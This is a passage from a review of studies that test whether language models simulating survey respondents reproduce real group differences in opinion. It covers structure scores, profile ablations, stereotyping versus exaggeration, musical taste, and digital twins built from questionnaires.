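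A model can also predict the differences between groups well and still do worse than the baseline, because it has the overall average wrong. Suppose that 30%, 40% and 60% of people in three groups say that most people can be trusted, and a model predicts 50%, 60% and 80%. It would get a perfect structure score because every difference between the groups is right, but it is 20 points too high for each group. The baseline predicts the average, 43%, for all three groups and is off by only 11 points on average.

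Like Chen and colleagues' lookup table, the baseline has the large advantage of starting with the correct average. The median model's overall average was 0.14 away from the survey's, while the real groups were only 0.09 to 0.15 away from the survey's average, depending on the question. A model with an average that far off would usually lose to the baseline even if it captured a fair amount of the differences between groups. Correcting the average would not fix most of these models, though, because a structure score of 0.06 means they have little to add to it.

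Chance also lowers the structure scores. A group contains about 39 respondents on average, so on a question that splits people evenly, its percentage can easily be 8 points too high or too low. No model can predict these chance errors, so even one that had learned the mapping perfectly would score below 1.

Some scores were much higher than the median, though. On religious attendance, Terra's combined score, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores, was 0.73. No model's written answers to that question scored above 0.833 for accuracy, so Terra's structure score must have been at least 0.46. An old version of GPT-3 had a combined score of zero on the same question. On the other four questions, Terra's combined scores were between 0.27 and 0.42, and it never beat the baseline's accuracy. The median of 0.06 mostly reflects small open models, two-thirds of them with extra training,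 so it is weaker evidence of what the largest models have learned.

The extra training on Mexican answers brought the models' average for Mexico closer to the real one but did not improve their knowledge of how Mexicans differ from one another, which shows that the two kinds of knowledge are separate.

### Removing parts of the profile

Researchers can also test what a description contributes by removing parts of it. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and ten questions from the 2020 ANES on subjects such as gay marriage, refugees and gun regulation. They created 5,441 simulated respondents, each with a race, age, gender, ideology, party, level of political interest, and habits of attending church and discussing politics. They compared the pooled simulated answers with the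 pooled human answers, using a measure of divergence that is 0 when two sets of answers are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

The last column translates each result into a simpler case, a yes-or-no question on which real people split evenly. It shows what percentage of a model's answers would have to be yes to produce the same divergence.

| What the model knew about each respondent | Divergence | Yes answers if the real figure is 50% |
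|---|---|---|
| All eight characteristics | 0.090 | 83% |
| All except ideology | 0.098 | 84% |
| All except ideology and party | 0.186 | 94% |
| Nothing | 0.265 | 98% |

Removing ideology alone made little difference, because party still indicated a respondent's politics. Removing both ideology and party accounted for about 55% of the increase from 0.090 to 0.265.

The model clearly did better with the description than without it, but it did not beat the average. On this measure it couldn't have, because a prediction that repeats the survey's overall percentages has a divergence of 0. The measure also doesn't show whether the model gave the right answers to the right people. As in the example of the young and the old, a model that exaggerates or reverses the difference between groups can still get the total right. Descriptions can therefore improve the total just by making the simulated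 people disagree with one another.

Chapala and colleagues checked this in a second test, one characteristic at a time. For each simulated group, such as Republicans, they measured how much closer its answers were to those of the matching real group than to those of other real groups, and called this difference the conditioning gain. A model that copied every group's answers perfectly would have a gain equal to the average divergence between the real groups.

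| Characteristic | Divergence between real groups | GPT-4.1-mini's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 0.132 | 0.085 |
| Party | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Church attendance | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| Discussing politics | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| Race | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Political interest | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Age | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Gender | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The model recovered about 79% of the difference between parties and 64% of the difference between ideologies. It recovered about a seventh of the difference between age groups and none of the difference between racial groups. Men and women answered these questions so similarly that there was almost no gender difference to recover.

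The results for race and age are weaker evidence than they seem that the model hasn't learned how opinions vary with these characteristics. The researchers drew each characteristic independently, so a simulated Black respondent was as likely to be a Republican as a simulated white one. In the real survey, racial groups also differ in party, ideology and churchgoing, and some of the gap between their answers comes from those differences. Even a model that had learned perfectly how opinions vary with personal characteristics would have missed that part of the gap, because the simulated groups didn't differ in those ways. Chapala and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and suggest drawing whole combinations of characteristics as they occur in the population.

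### Why party may be easier to learn than age

The simplest reason is that party and ideology predict more than age does. The real ideological groups differed about nineteen times as much as the age groups, so a model that gets ideology right avoids far more errors in predicting political text than one that gets age right.

Political writers also often state which side they are on, as some of the biographies in Jones's datasets do. Anything published on a party website, in a partisan magazine or on a forum for conservatives carries a political label, even when its writer gives no age or income. Pollsters report nearly every political question by party, and journalists repeat those figures more readily than breakdowns by education.

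Models can also learn how opinions vary with ideology without knowing who wrote a text. Words such as "conservative" partly mean a set of positions, and an encyclopaedia article on conservatism lists them. A model can learn from the article that conservatives tend to oppose stricter gun laws, even if it has never read a text by a conservative. An age such as 52 doesn't imply a set of positions in this way. If models rely mainly on this shortcut, their success with ideology is weak evidence that they can learn how preferences vary with age or family situation, the ability that Abdel Haq and colleagues doubted.

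All these explanations fit the results, so the experiment can't separate them. A researcher could try political labels whose meaning doesn't reveal the answer, for example by asking how supporters of two parties differ on a local planning dispute. If a model still got the difference right, that would mean it had learned something about the supporters themselves.

### Asking about the whole group at once

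In a silicon sample, the model answers as one person at a time, which may hide some of what it has learned. If 70% of a group favours a proposal, a model that picks the most likely answer for each simulated member will have all of them in favour, even if it would estimate 70% when asked for the group's level of support.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two ways of asking. They used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and sorted respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and whether they were white. For each group and question, GPT-4o-mini answered 20 times as one member of the group, explaining its reasoning each time. Separately, it estimated the share of the group that would choose each option.

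The direct estimate was closer to the real answers in 77% of the 1,680 cases. The simulated members agreed with one another far too much, and in many cases all 20 gave the same answer. The direct estimates had about the right amount of disagreement, slightly too much on average. Their average answer was also closer to the real group's average, by about 10% of the length of the scale. Simulated members did better mainly where nearly everyone in the real group agreed.

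Some of the information that seems to be missing from a silicon sample is therefore in the model but goes unused when it plays a person. Chapala and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. When they asked what "this respondent" would think instead of addressing the model as the respondent, GPT-4.1-mini's answers leaned less towards socially approved options. Neither result shows that the unused information is about differences between groups. Gong and colleagues scored each group separately but did not compare the direct estimates with a baseline that used only the overall average, so their method may mainly improve estimates of what Americans in general think.

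The model's errors varied with a group's politics. The distance from the real answers averaged 0.090. It was about 0.015 larger for conservative and very conservative groups than for moderates, and almost the same for liberals as for moderates. The model's estimate of a group's average position was also worst for the very conservative. Gender made no measurable difference to accuracy, and race made none to the overall distance.

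Equal accuracy for men and women is weak evidence that a model has learned how their views differ, because a model that ignores gender will be about equally accurate for both where their views are nearly the same. The result for conservatives may be related to the lean towards approved answers. Chapala and colleagues found that on every question with an approved side, that side was also the more left-wing one, so a model that leans that way regardless of the profile will be furthest from conservatives' answers. The researchers suspect that post-training causes some of the lean, but they tested no base models.

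The errors were also fairly predictable. A regression using only the question, the group and the form of the prompt explained about half of the variation in the distance on questions not used to fit it. The same approach had no predictive power for the simulated members. A pollster could use such a regression to decide which groups to interview and which groups' answers to predict with the model.

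### Groups and countries with less text

If models learn about groups from their training text, their predictions should be least accurate for the groups that appear in it least. Evidence from Singapore fits this expectation. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) reports a study by Tan and colleagues (2026) in which simulated answers were most accurate for young, male, Chinese, Christian Singaporeans and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

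Lam and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the profiles of 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey and asked it 27 questions about immigration and what kinds of behaviour can be justified. The model reproduced the population's averages moderately well, but it understated how much people disagreed and combined opinions in ways that real Singaporeans don't. Having it fill in the whole questionnaire at once cost half as much as asking one question at a time and worked at least as well. The study had no American sample answering the same questions, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4 does worse in Singapore than in the United States.

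Two other studies allow a rough comparison of countries. Chen and colleagues' language models matched a lookup table on American questions and did much worse than one on the World Values Survey, though the questions also differed. Da Silva and colleagues used the same four questions in every country. Averaged over the models, the combined score was 0.29 for the United States, 0.27 for Germany and Australia, and 0.22 for Mexico and Russia.

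This order fits the idea that the amount of text matters, but Germany's score is as high as Australia's even though Australians write in English. All the prompts were in English, which may have lowered the scores for Mexicans and Russians regardless of how much text about them was in the training data. The results by age don't fit the explanation well either. The combined score was about 0.21 for people under 35 and 0.31 for those aged 65 and over, and there is little reason to think that older people write more of the web. Few of the groups were aged 75 and over, so the figure for the oldest people is uncertain.

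A model can also be less accurate for minorities even if it has learned no more about the majority. If 60% of a majority and 40% of a minority say yes, and the majority makes up three-quarters of the population, the average is 55%. A model that predicts this average for both groups is off by 5 points for the majority and 15 for the minority, so it appears to have learned about the majority alone when it has learned about neither group. To rule this out, a comparison of accuracy between Chinese and Malay Singaporeans needs a baseline for each group.

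No published study appears to relate a model's accuracy for different groups to a count of the training text by or about those groups. Such a study would be possible for models trained on open corpora such as Dolma.

### Have the models simply read the results?

None of these studies rules out that the models were repeating published results. The Cooperative Election Study published its 2022 data in March 2023, and GPT-4o-mini's training data extends to October 2023. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the results for their groups were in the training text, but they can't rule it out because OpenAI doesn't disclose what the model was trained on. Asking for a group's percentages may encourage recall, because the question resembles a row in a poll table. The World Values Survey answers that da Silva and colleagues used are older, and researchers have been writing about them for years.

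Most of the models can't have fully memorized the World Values Survey's published results, because they got the averages wrong. Pollsters are also unlikely to have published a separate figure for employed, divorced Russian women of a certain age and education. Memorization is a more plausible explanation for the differences between Democrats and Republicans, which pollsters publish often and which GPT-4.1-mini reproduced best.

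Chapala and colleagues also compared their simulation with the 2024 ANES, whose results are less likely to have been in the training data of GPT-4.1-mini, released in April 2025. On the eight questions that both surveys asked, the model was as far from the human answers in 2024 as in 2020. The difference in how strongly the answers leaned towards the approved side averaged 0.19 in both years, out of a maximum of 1. If the model had been reproducing the 2020 results, it should have been closer to the human answers in 2020. But the questions were the same, so anything the model had learned from earlier polls would have helped in both years, and the comparison covers the population as a whole. It doesn't show whether the model would correctly predict the gap between the parties on a question that nobody had asked before.

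## Do the simulated differences match real groups or stereotypes of them?

When a model answers differently as a woman and as a man, it may be reproducing what people say about women and men rather than how they actually differ. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that current training makes this likely. Since training text rarely describes its authors, a model learns about a group largely from texts that name the group, and outsiders write such texts at least as often as members do. A model told to speak as a member may therefore answer as outsiders imagine members would.

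For example, when the researchers asked GPT-4 to give its thoughts on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it might perceive the issue differently because it couldn't fully see pictures of crowds at the border. People with impaired vision presumably have views on immigration that are unrelated to their eyesight.

### Members, outsiders and models

To test the argument, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 Americans and compared what members of a group wrote as themselves, what outsiders wrote when imitating members, and what a model wrote when told to be a member. They covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender combined, and collected 100 answers per identity from each source. The four models, all from 2023, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama 2 Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored.

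One of the nine questions asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Two were about politics, on topics where the groups' survey answers differed most. Three were annotation tasks, such as explaining whether a message is toxic. The last three tested only how varied the models' answers were, without comparing them with people's.

People and models answered in their own words, and the researchers deleted words that named the group. They used six measures of similarity between the models' answers and people's answers. For one, software converted each answer into numbers that reflect its meaning, and the researchers checked whether each model answer was closer to the nearest answer from a group member or the nearest from an outsider. Other measures counted shared words or compared ratings on a five-point scale. Six measures and four models give 24 comparisons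 per question. For the groups that Wang and colleagues single out, the table shows how many of these comparisons placed the model significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Identity the model took on | Life in the group (24 comparisons) | Politics (48 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |
| Member of Generation Z | – | 27 |
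| Woman | – | 26 |

If the models had been equally close to members and outsiders, only a few percent of the comparisons should have come out this way. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because all six measures score the same texts.

The researchers think the effect is strongest for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans seldom mention being white because they tend to regard it as normal, while other people have more reason to bring it up. Non-binary and visually impaired people are few, and many others write about them. Although members' and outsiders' answers differed more clearly for Black Americans than for most other groups, the effect was not consistent for them, which would make sense if Black writers often discuss being Black.

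The effect did not appear in the annotation tasks. Identity made little difference to how either people or models answered, so there was hardly any group difference to misrepresent.

For many other identities and questions, members and outsiders did not differ significantly either, so a model can be closer to the outsiders without being far from the members. A model may also resemble outsiders without having learned from their texts. A sighted person who imitates a blind one has no experiences of blindness to report and has to fall back on generalities, and so does a model that knows only the label. Their answers may be alike because both lack personal detail. Wang and colleagues did not trace any answer to its training text, so their experiment shows a resemblance to outsiders but not its source.

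### Names instead of labels

If the problem is that group labels come mostly from other people, a cue from the writers themselves should work better. A person's name often appears above their own text, so Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, and "a Black woman" with names such as Ebony Washington.

With names instead of labels, the answers usually moved closer to those of Black men and women, though not all the way. Black men on Llama 2 were an exception, and names for white men and women helped less. The prompts with names also told the model to speak "exactly like" the person, while those with labels asked for the perspective of a group member. This difference in wording could account for part of the improvement, but it applied to white names too, so it can't easily explain why Black names helped more.

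The result suggests that the models had learned something about how Black Americans describe their lives that the label did not bring out. Altenburger and colleagues' Facebook experiment had a similar result, with Llama writing more human-like replies from the posts alone than from posts with labels added. However, names are of limited use to pollsters because they reveal little about age and nothing about impaired vision or whether someone is non-binary.

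### Less variety within a group

Wang and colleagues also argue that models understate the differences between members of the same group. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the text that actually follows, and they expect this to favour the most common answer over the rest. In their data, the models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five steps on the rating scale. When asked to write as non-binary people, models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, while one real respondent said they used both "he" and "they".

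The researchers also raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes the model choose unlikely words more often, from the usual 1.0 to 1.4. GPT-4 then wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

The models clearly lack variety, but the training rule is a doubtful explanation for it. Suppose 70% of a group say yes and the model gives "yes" a probability p. The average penalty in training is

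−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The expected loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. It rises to 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 1.39 at p = 0.99. Pretraining therefore penalises a model that gives the minority answer too little probability. A model that drew its answers from well-trained probabilities would say no 30% of the time, so something other than pretraining must narrow the answers. All four models had been through post-training, which Wang and colleagues suspect is the cause in OpenAI's two models.

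A narrow range is also not always a mistake. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and asked 55 questions about values. The profiles included age, education, occupation, social class, continent and immigration status, among other details. For each person, the researchers correlated the model's 55 answers with the person's own, then averaged these correlations. They also counted how often the model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of the person's group.

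| Model | Agreement without profile | Agreement with profile | People pulled towards their group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 81% |

Profiles improved agreement for five of the seven models. The largest gain, 0.269 for the larger Llama model, is suspicious because the traits in these profiles usually predict values too weakly to make that much difference. A profile may simply lead a model to answer like an ordinary survey respondent instead of an assistant. Giving the model another person's profile, as the audit *Necessary for What?* did, would show how much of the gain depends on having the correct profile.

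Zhong and colleagues compare the last column with a human baseline of 50% and conclude that the five improved models achieve their accuracy by stereotyping. The baseline is 50% because, if two people are picked at random from the same group, each is equally likely to be the one closer to the group's typical answers. But correct knowledge of groups would also produce a high percentage. A forecaster who knew the mapping perfectly, but had only the profile, would predict answers near the middle of the group. If the typical answer is 5 and one member says 8, the best prediction for that member is still about 5.

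Preserving variety also makes predictions about individuals less accurate. When 70% of a group say yes, a model that always predicts yes is right about 70% of its members. A model that predicts yes at random 70% of the time gives a realistic spread of answers but is right about only 58% of members. A silicon sample needs that spread, but an assistant predicting what one user values does better with the typical answer.

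The researchers also shuffled people between groups 10,000 times. In the five improved models, the pull towards the group was stronger for the real groups than for nearly all the shuffled ones, on all six traits, so those models seem to have learned something about the real groups. In five of the seven models, the groups were also further apart than in the survey, which suggests that models exaggerate the differences between groups.

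### Wrong size or no knowledge

A stereotype can be a distorted version of something true. A model that doubles every difference between young and old people has still learned which way each difference goes, and a researcher who discovers the doubling can correct it by halving the differences. No such correction is possible if a model's differences are unrelated to the real ones. This distinction matters for Abdel Haq and colleagues' doubt, because only the second model has failed to learn how preferences vary with personal characteristics.

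Telling the two apart takes several questions and two numbers. For each question, a researcher subtracts the old people's percentage of yes answers from the young people's, once for real people and once for the model. The correlation between the real and simulated gaps shows whether the model has the pattern right. The slope shows by how many points the simulated gap grows, on average, when the real gap grows by one. The two are related:

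slope = correlation × (spread of simulated gaps / spread of real gaps)

where the spread is the standard deviation across questions. In the invented example below, the gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means that young people say yes more often.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 | | |
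| Model that exaggerates | 40 | 20 | 0 | −20 | 1 | 2 |
| Model that has it backwards | −20 | −10 | 0 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Model that invents gaps | 10 | 10 | −20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average-only baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The inventing model has no information about the groups, but its gaps average 15 points in size, compared with 10 for real people. A researcher who looked only at the size of the gaps would therefore think that the model exaggerates real differences. The inflated distances in Zhong and colleagues' study could reflect either exaggeration or invention.

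The comparison also has to include the direction of each gap. The backwards model puts young and old people exactly as far apart as they really are, so it gets a perfect score on any measure that compares only distances, such as da Silva and colleagues' structure score.

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) divided people into groups by up to four traits at a time and looked for pairs of groups that disagreed strongly about political questions, moral dilemmas or the look of websites. Models then answered as members of both groups. If the models had learned which groups disagree most, their answers should have differed most for those pairs. But the correlations between simulated and real disagreement ranged from −0.37, for GPT-4o on websites, to 0.30, for a small Qwen base model on politics, and only five of the 16 were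 positive.

These figures are weaker evidence that the models know nothing about the groups than they appear, because of how the pairs were chosen. Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept only pairs with a lot of disagreement, so the human distances varied less than they would have across all pairs, which lowers the correlation. If the correlation across all pairs were 0.5 and the selected pairs varied only 30% as much, it would drop to about 0.17. Groups defined by four traits can also be small, so some pairs will have been included by chance. Neither problem readily explains a correlation as low as −0.37, so GPT-4o probably misjudged which groups disagree most about websites. The test can't show whether GPT-4o also got the direction of their disagreements wrong.

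### Musical taste

*Tastes without distinction*, a study of musical taste by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports enough to calculate both numbers. The researchers gave three models the profiles of 9,249 Americans who had answered the 2012 Survey of Public Participation in the Arts. GPT-4.1 answered 30 times as each person, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each answered 15 times, which produced 554,940 simulated respondents. Each respondent selected which of 17 kinds of music they liked. The profiles contained age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Because the profiles came from real people, these traits occurred in realistic combinations, unlike in Chapala and colleagues' simulation.

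Real people liked 24% of the genres on average, but the models' simulated versions of them liked between 40% and 46%. This overestimate mostly cancels out when one group's figure is subtracted from another's, except for genres that almost all simulated respondents like. For example, about 96% of GPT-4.1's simulated respondents liked classic rock, which leaves little room for groups to differ.

For each genre, Ma and colleagues used a regression to estimate how liking it varies with one trait when the other traits stay the same. They report the real figure and the models' average error, which add up to the simulated figure. The table shows some of the results in percentage points.

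| Genre | Women minus men, real | Women minus men, simulated | White minus non-white, real | White minus non-white, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadway musicals | 10.7 | 56.0 | 5.9 | 15.5 |
| Pop | 8.3 | 41.1 | 7.5 | −16.5 |
| Classical | 3.2 | 15.7 | 6.1 | 11.9 |
| Country | 5.4 | 0.8 | 20.2 | 43.1 |
| Gospel | 9.7 | 9.4 | −12.9 | −6.1 |
| Folk | 0.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 48.3 |
| Hip-hop | 1.5 | −1.6 | −11.0 | −43.0 |
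| Reggae | 1.5 | −2.1 | −3.9 | −40.4 |

The models made some real differences far too large, such as women's greater liking for musicals and white people's greater liking for folk. They reversed others, such as white Americans' somewhat greater liking for pop, and almost erased women's preference for country music.

The simulation distorts age and income differences in similar ways. Older Americans like alternative rock only slightly less than younger ones, but in the simulation this link was about twenty times as strong. Older people also like classic rock more, but the simulated age difference was less than half the real one, probably in part because nearly all the simulated respondents liked it. In the survey, income is almost unrelated to liking classical music, jazz, blues or opera. The models made all four more popular with the rich, a pattern that Ma and colleagues associate with the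 mid-20th century. This link may once have held, and a lot of text may still describe it.

The correlations and slopes below are calculated from the published figures for all 17 genres. The paper itself doesn't report them.

| Trait | Correlation of real and simulated links | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.79 | 2.3 |
| Gender | 0.78 | 3.5 |
| Age | 0.72 | 1.7 |
| Income | 0.54 | 1.8 |

For race, gender and age, the simulated differences mostly ran in the right direction but were about two to three times too large, which suggests that the models learned which genres lean towards which group but not how strongly. These figures are rough because they cover only 17 genres, and a correlation of 0.78 could easily be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The gender result depends heavily on musicals and pop. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.5 and the slope to about 1, so the models exaggerated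 a few well-known differences and were mediocre on the rest. The income figures are not very informative, because most of the real links between income and genre preference are close to zero.

A high correlation still leaves large errors. For race, nearly 40% of the variation in the simulated gaps is unrelated to the real ones. To correct the simulated racial gaps, a researcher would have to shrink them to about a quarter of their size, and the gap for pop would still be in the wrong direction. Finding the right correction requires human answers for at least some genres, and the same correction might not work for films or food.

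The simulation also failed to reproduce which tastes go together. Across the 136 pairs of genres, the strength of the link between two tastes in the simulation had a correlation of only 0.06 with its strength in the survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 in the survey and 0.61 in the simulation. The scale doesn't show direction, but the racial gaps suggest that the simulated fans of one disliked the other. Simulated respondents with similar profiles end up with similar tastes because they have little besides the profile to determine them, while real people's tastes also depend on friends, parents and chance.

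Ma and colleagues suspect that the training text is responsible. The internet is full of claims that opera is for the elite and hip-hop for the young, but it contains much less information about who actually listens to what. This would explain why the models did better on direction than on size. A statement that women like musicals, whether written by a woman or a man, gives the direction of the gap but not its size of 10.7 points. Memorization of published results is also possible, since sociologists have used this survey for decades, but it is less plausible because the models should then have got the sizes right.

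The exaggeration could also arise when the model answers. If a model has correctly learned that 55% of women and 45% of men like a genre, but gives every simulated person the more likely answer for their group, all the women will like it and none of the men will, so a gap of 10 points becomes one of 100. A researcher could check this by prompting the same models for each group's percentage directly, as Gong and colleagues did, and recalculating the slope. If it fell to about 1, that would show the models had learned the size of the differences.

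## Does knowing more about the person help where demographics do not?

A profile of age, sex, income and education leaves out most of what makes people differ, so some researchers have given models a person's earlier answers, an interview or a life story. Comparing the results with those from a demographic profile shows whether the richer information helps, and can also show what a model has learned from its training text.

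### Which preferences go together

Text without author labels still shows which preferences occur in the same person. A blogger who complains about night shifts and longs for a small town has revealed two of her preferences, whatever her age. From enough such texts, a model can learn

p(choice | the person's other choices)

without learning p(choice | characteristics). The two clusters without names illustrate the difference. A model trained on text with no ages can't tell which cluster is the old one, so a stated age doesn't help it. An earlier answer does help, because it shows which cluster the person probably belongs to.

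Suppose clusters A and B are the same size, and 70% of A and 50% of B support a proposal, while 80% of A but only 20% of B want a shorter commute. For someone the model knows nothing about, it predicts 60% support. Someone who wants a shorter commute has an 80% chance of belonging to A, so the prediction rises to 66%. After three separate answers that each point to A this strongly, the prediction is almost 70%.

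A model that predicts well from earlier answers but badly from traits would therefore fit Abdel Haq and colleagues' suspicion. GPT-5.4's direct choices improved more with eight answers about attitudes than with four traits, and Orlikowski and colleagues' trained model improved more with an annotator's number than with the annotator's traits. But the same pattern would appear if traits predicted less than other answers do, as in the Taiwanese election survey. So we need a separate estimate of the available gain for each kind of information.

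### Fifty statements by the same person

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) turned World Values Survey answers into sentences such as "I believe in hell". A model read 50 to 200 of a person's statements, then had to pick the statement that person had chosen for each of 39 other questions. The test covered 800 people from around the world.

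GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, was right 54.8% of the time when given no information about the person. Its accuracy rose to 60.6% with 50 of the person's own statements and to 60.3% with demographics alone. Adding demographics to the statements raised accuracy slightly, but the gain could be due to chance.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The broad version of the test only distinguishes, for example, agreeing from disagreeing, while the finer version also distinguishes how strongly a person agrees or disagrees.

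| Prediction | Broad answers | Finer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Most common answer among the 24 most similar people | 73.7 | 59.5 |

Always giving the most common answer beat GPT-4o in every condition. On the broad version, it also narrowly beat the best of the ten models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 64.7% with 200 statements. The statements did contain useful information, since a vote among the 24 people with the most similar statements was right far more often.

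Jiang and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on other respondents, which gives a rough estimate of how much each kind of information helps. On broad answers, the version trained and tested on demographics reached 67.4% accuracy, 2.5 points more than always guessing the most common answer. The version trained and tested on value statements reached 73.5%, a gain of 8.5 points, which is over three times as large.

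GPT-4o started 10 points below the score from always guessing the most common answer, so it could gain a lot just by learning what people generally say. If demographics can add only 2.5 points, at least 3 of the 5.5 points it gained when given them must have come from better guesses about people in general. Its 8.7-point gain from 200 statements could have come from the same improvement.

Results by subject are better evidence that GPT-4o has learned which values go together. With no information about the person, it answered 37% of the questions about religion correctly. Giving it 20 statements about the person's ethical views, such as whether suicide can be justified, raised this to 64%. With 32 statements about political interest and participation, it scored 34%, as it did with 18 about security. The model must have connected ethical views with faith, because if any facts about a person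 were enough to make it answer more like an ordinary respondent, all three sets should have helped.

Adding demographics to the statements clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions, which fits less well with the idea that models learn how values relate to each other more easily than how values relate to traits. Jiang and colleagues think the model had trouble interpreting the statements and could use demographic labels more easily. They also gave it up to 31 demographic facts, including country, income, parents' education and religious denomination, whereas GPT-5.4 was given only four traits. Knowing a person's denomination helps a good deal in predicting whether he believes in hell, and encyclopaedias describe what churches teach.

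### Digital twins from questionnaires

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person, which researchers often build from a long questionnaire. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that built twins of 2,058 Americans from answers to 500 questions and showed that so much detail can improve the match with real people. In their own study, Garzón, Baron and colleagues simulated the same people twice, once from seven traits and once from those traits plus the rest of a questionnaire, about 175 answers in all.

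The people were over 50, lived in France, Germany or Spain, and had taken part in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe in 2021 and 2022. Privacy rules prohibited sending the data to commercial services, so the researchers used Qwen3 14B, a small open model. For comparison, they trained a random forest on other people's answers to each target question.

The table shows six of the 15 questions tested. The first three scores are correlations with people's real answers. The others are weighted F1, a score for correct guesses that gives common answers more weight. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

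| Question | Seven traits | Traits and survey answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to a given age | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full time after 63 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Willingness to take financial risks | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Own health | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Value of savings after two years | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

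The survey answers improved individual predictions on 14 of the 15 questions and left the score on the other unchanged. The gains varied a lot. The score for people's own computer skills rose only from 0.25 to 0.28, while the score for how often they needed help with medical instructions rose from 0.28 to 0.67.

On several questions, Qwen did about as well as the random forest without having been trained on them. This suggests that it had learned from text how attitudes and circumstances go together. However, the random forests were a modest baseline, with 5 to 50 shallow trees each. Garzón and colleagues also removed only the target question from each questionnaire, so closely related answers remained. Predicting how healthy someone feels from answers about energy and illness requires less knowledge of people than predicting it from age and income.

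The study has no random forest that uses only the seven traits, so we can't tell whether the trait-based simulations failed to use available information or had little to use. Either could explain the correlation of 0.08 for working after 63.

The savings question shows another problem, which is that a model that can work out the correct answer must still predict wrong answers for people who can't. Respondents had to say what €2,000 would be worth after two years at 10% interest. Given only traits, the model gave the correct answer, €2,420, for nearly everyone, though many real people get it wrong. Given the survey answers, it sometimes made the common mistake of ignoring interest on interest, but less often than real people do.

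### Reproducing a study instead of a person

Garzón and colleagues then tried to reproduce an American study of 270 working adults, which related retirement saving to financial knowledge, thinking about the future, and willingness to take risks. They based the simulated people on respondents to the 2004 General Social Survey, again describing each one either by seven traits alone or by those traits plus an average of 465 other answers.

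The coefficients in the table show how many standard deviations saving rises when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. A combined effect means that one factor's influence depends on another, as when willingness to take risks matters more for people who think about the future. Results in brackets were not statistically significant, and a dash means the study found no clear effect.

| Effect on saving | Real people | Seven traits | With survey answers |
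|---|---|---|---|
| Financial knowledge | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Thinking about the future | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Taking risks | 0.16 | 0.16 | (0.05) |
| Risk and future combined | 0.13 | – | −0.09 |
| Knowledge and future combined | – | – | 0.09 |
| All three combined | −0.19 | (−0.05) | −0.09 |

The simulations with survey answers produced three significant combined effects. One had the right sign, another had the wrong sign, and the third did not exist in the original study. Garzón and colleagues are therefore generous in emphasising that only these simulations reproduced the combined effects. For each of the three separate effects, the simulations built from traits were closer to real people. More information about individuals improved predictions of their answers without making the relations between attitudes more accurate overall.

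Attitudes were also more closely related to each other in both simulations than among real people. The factors explained 59% of the variance in saving among real people, 81% in the simulation based on traits and 85% in the one with survey answers.

### Two-hour interviews

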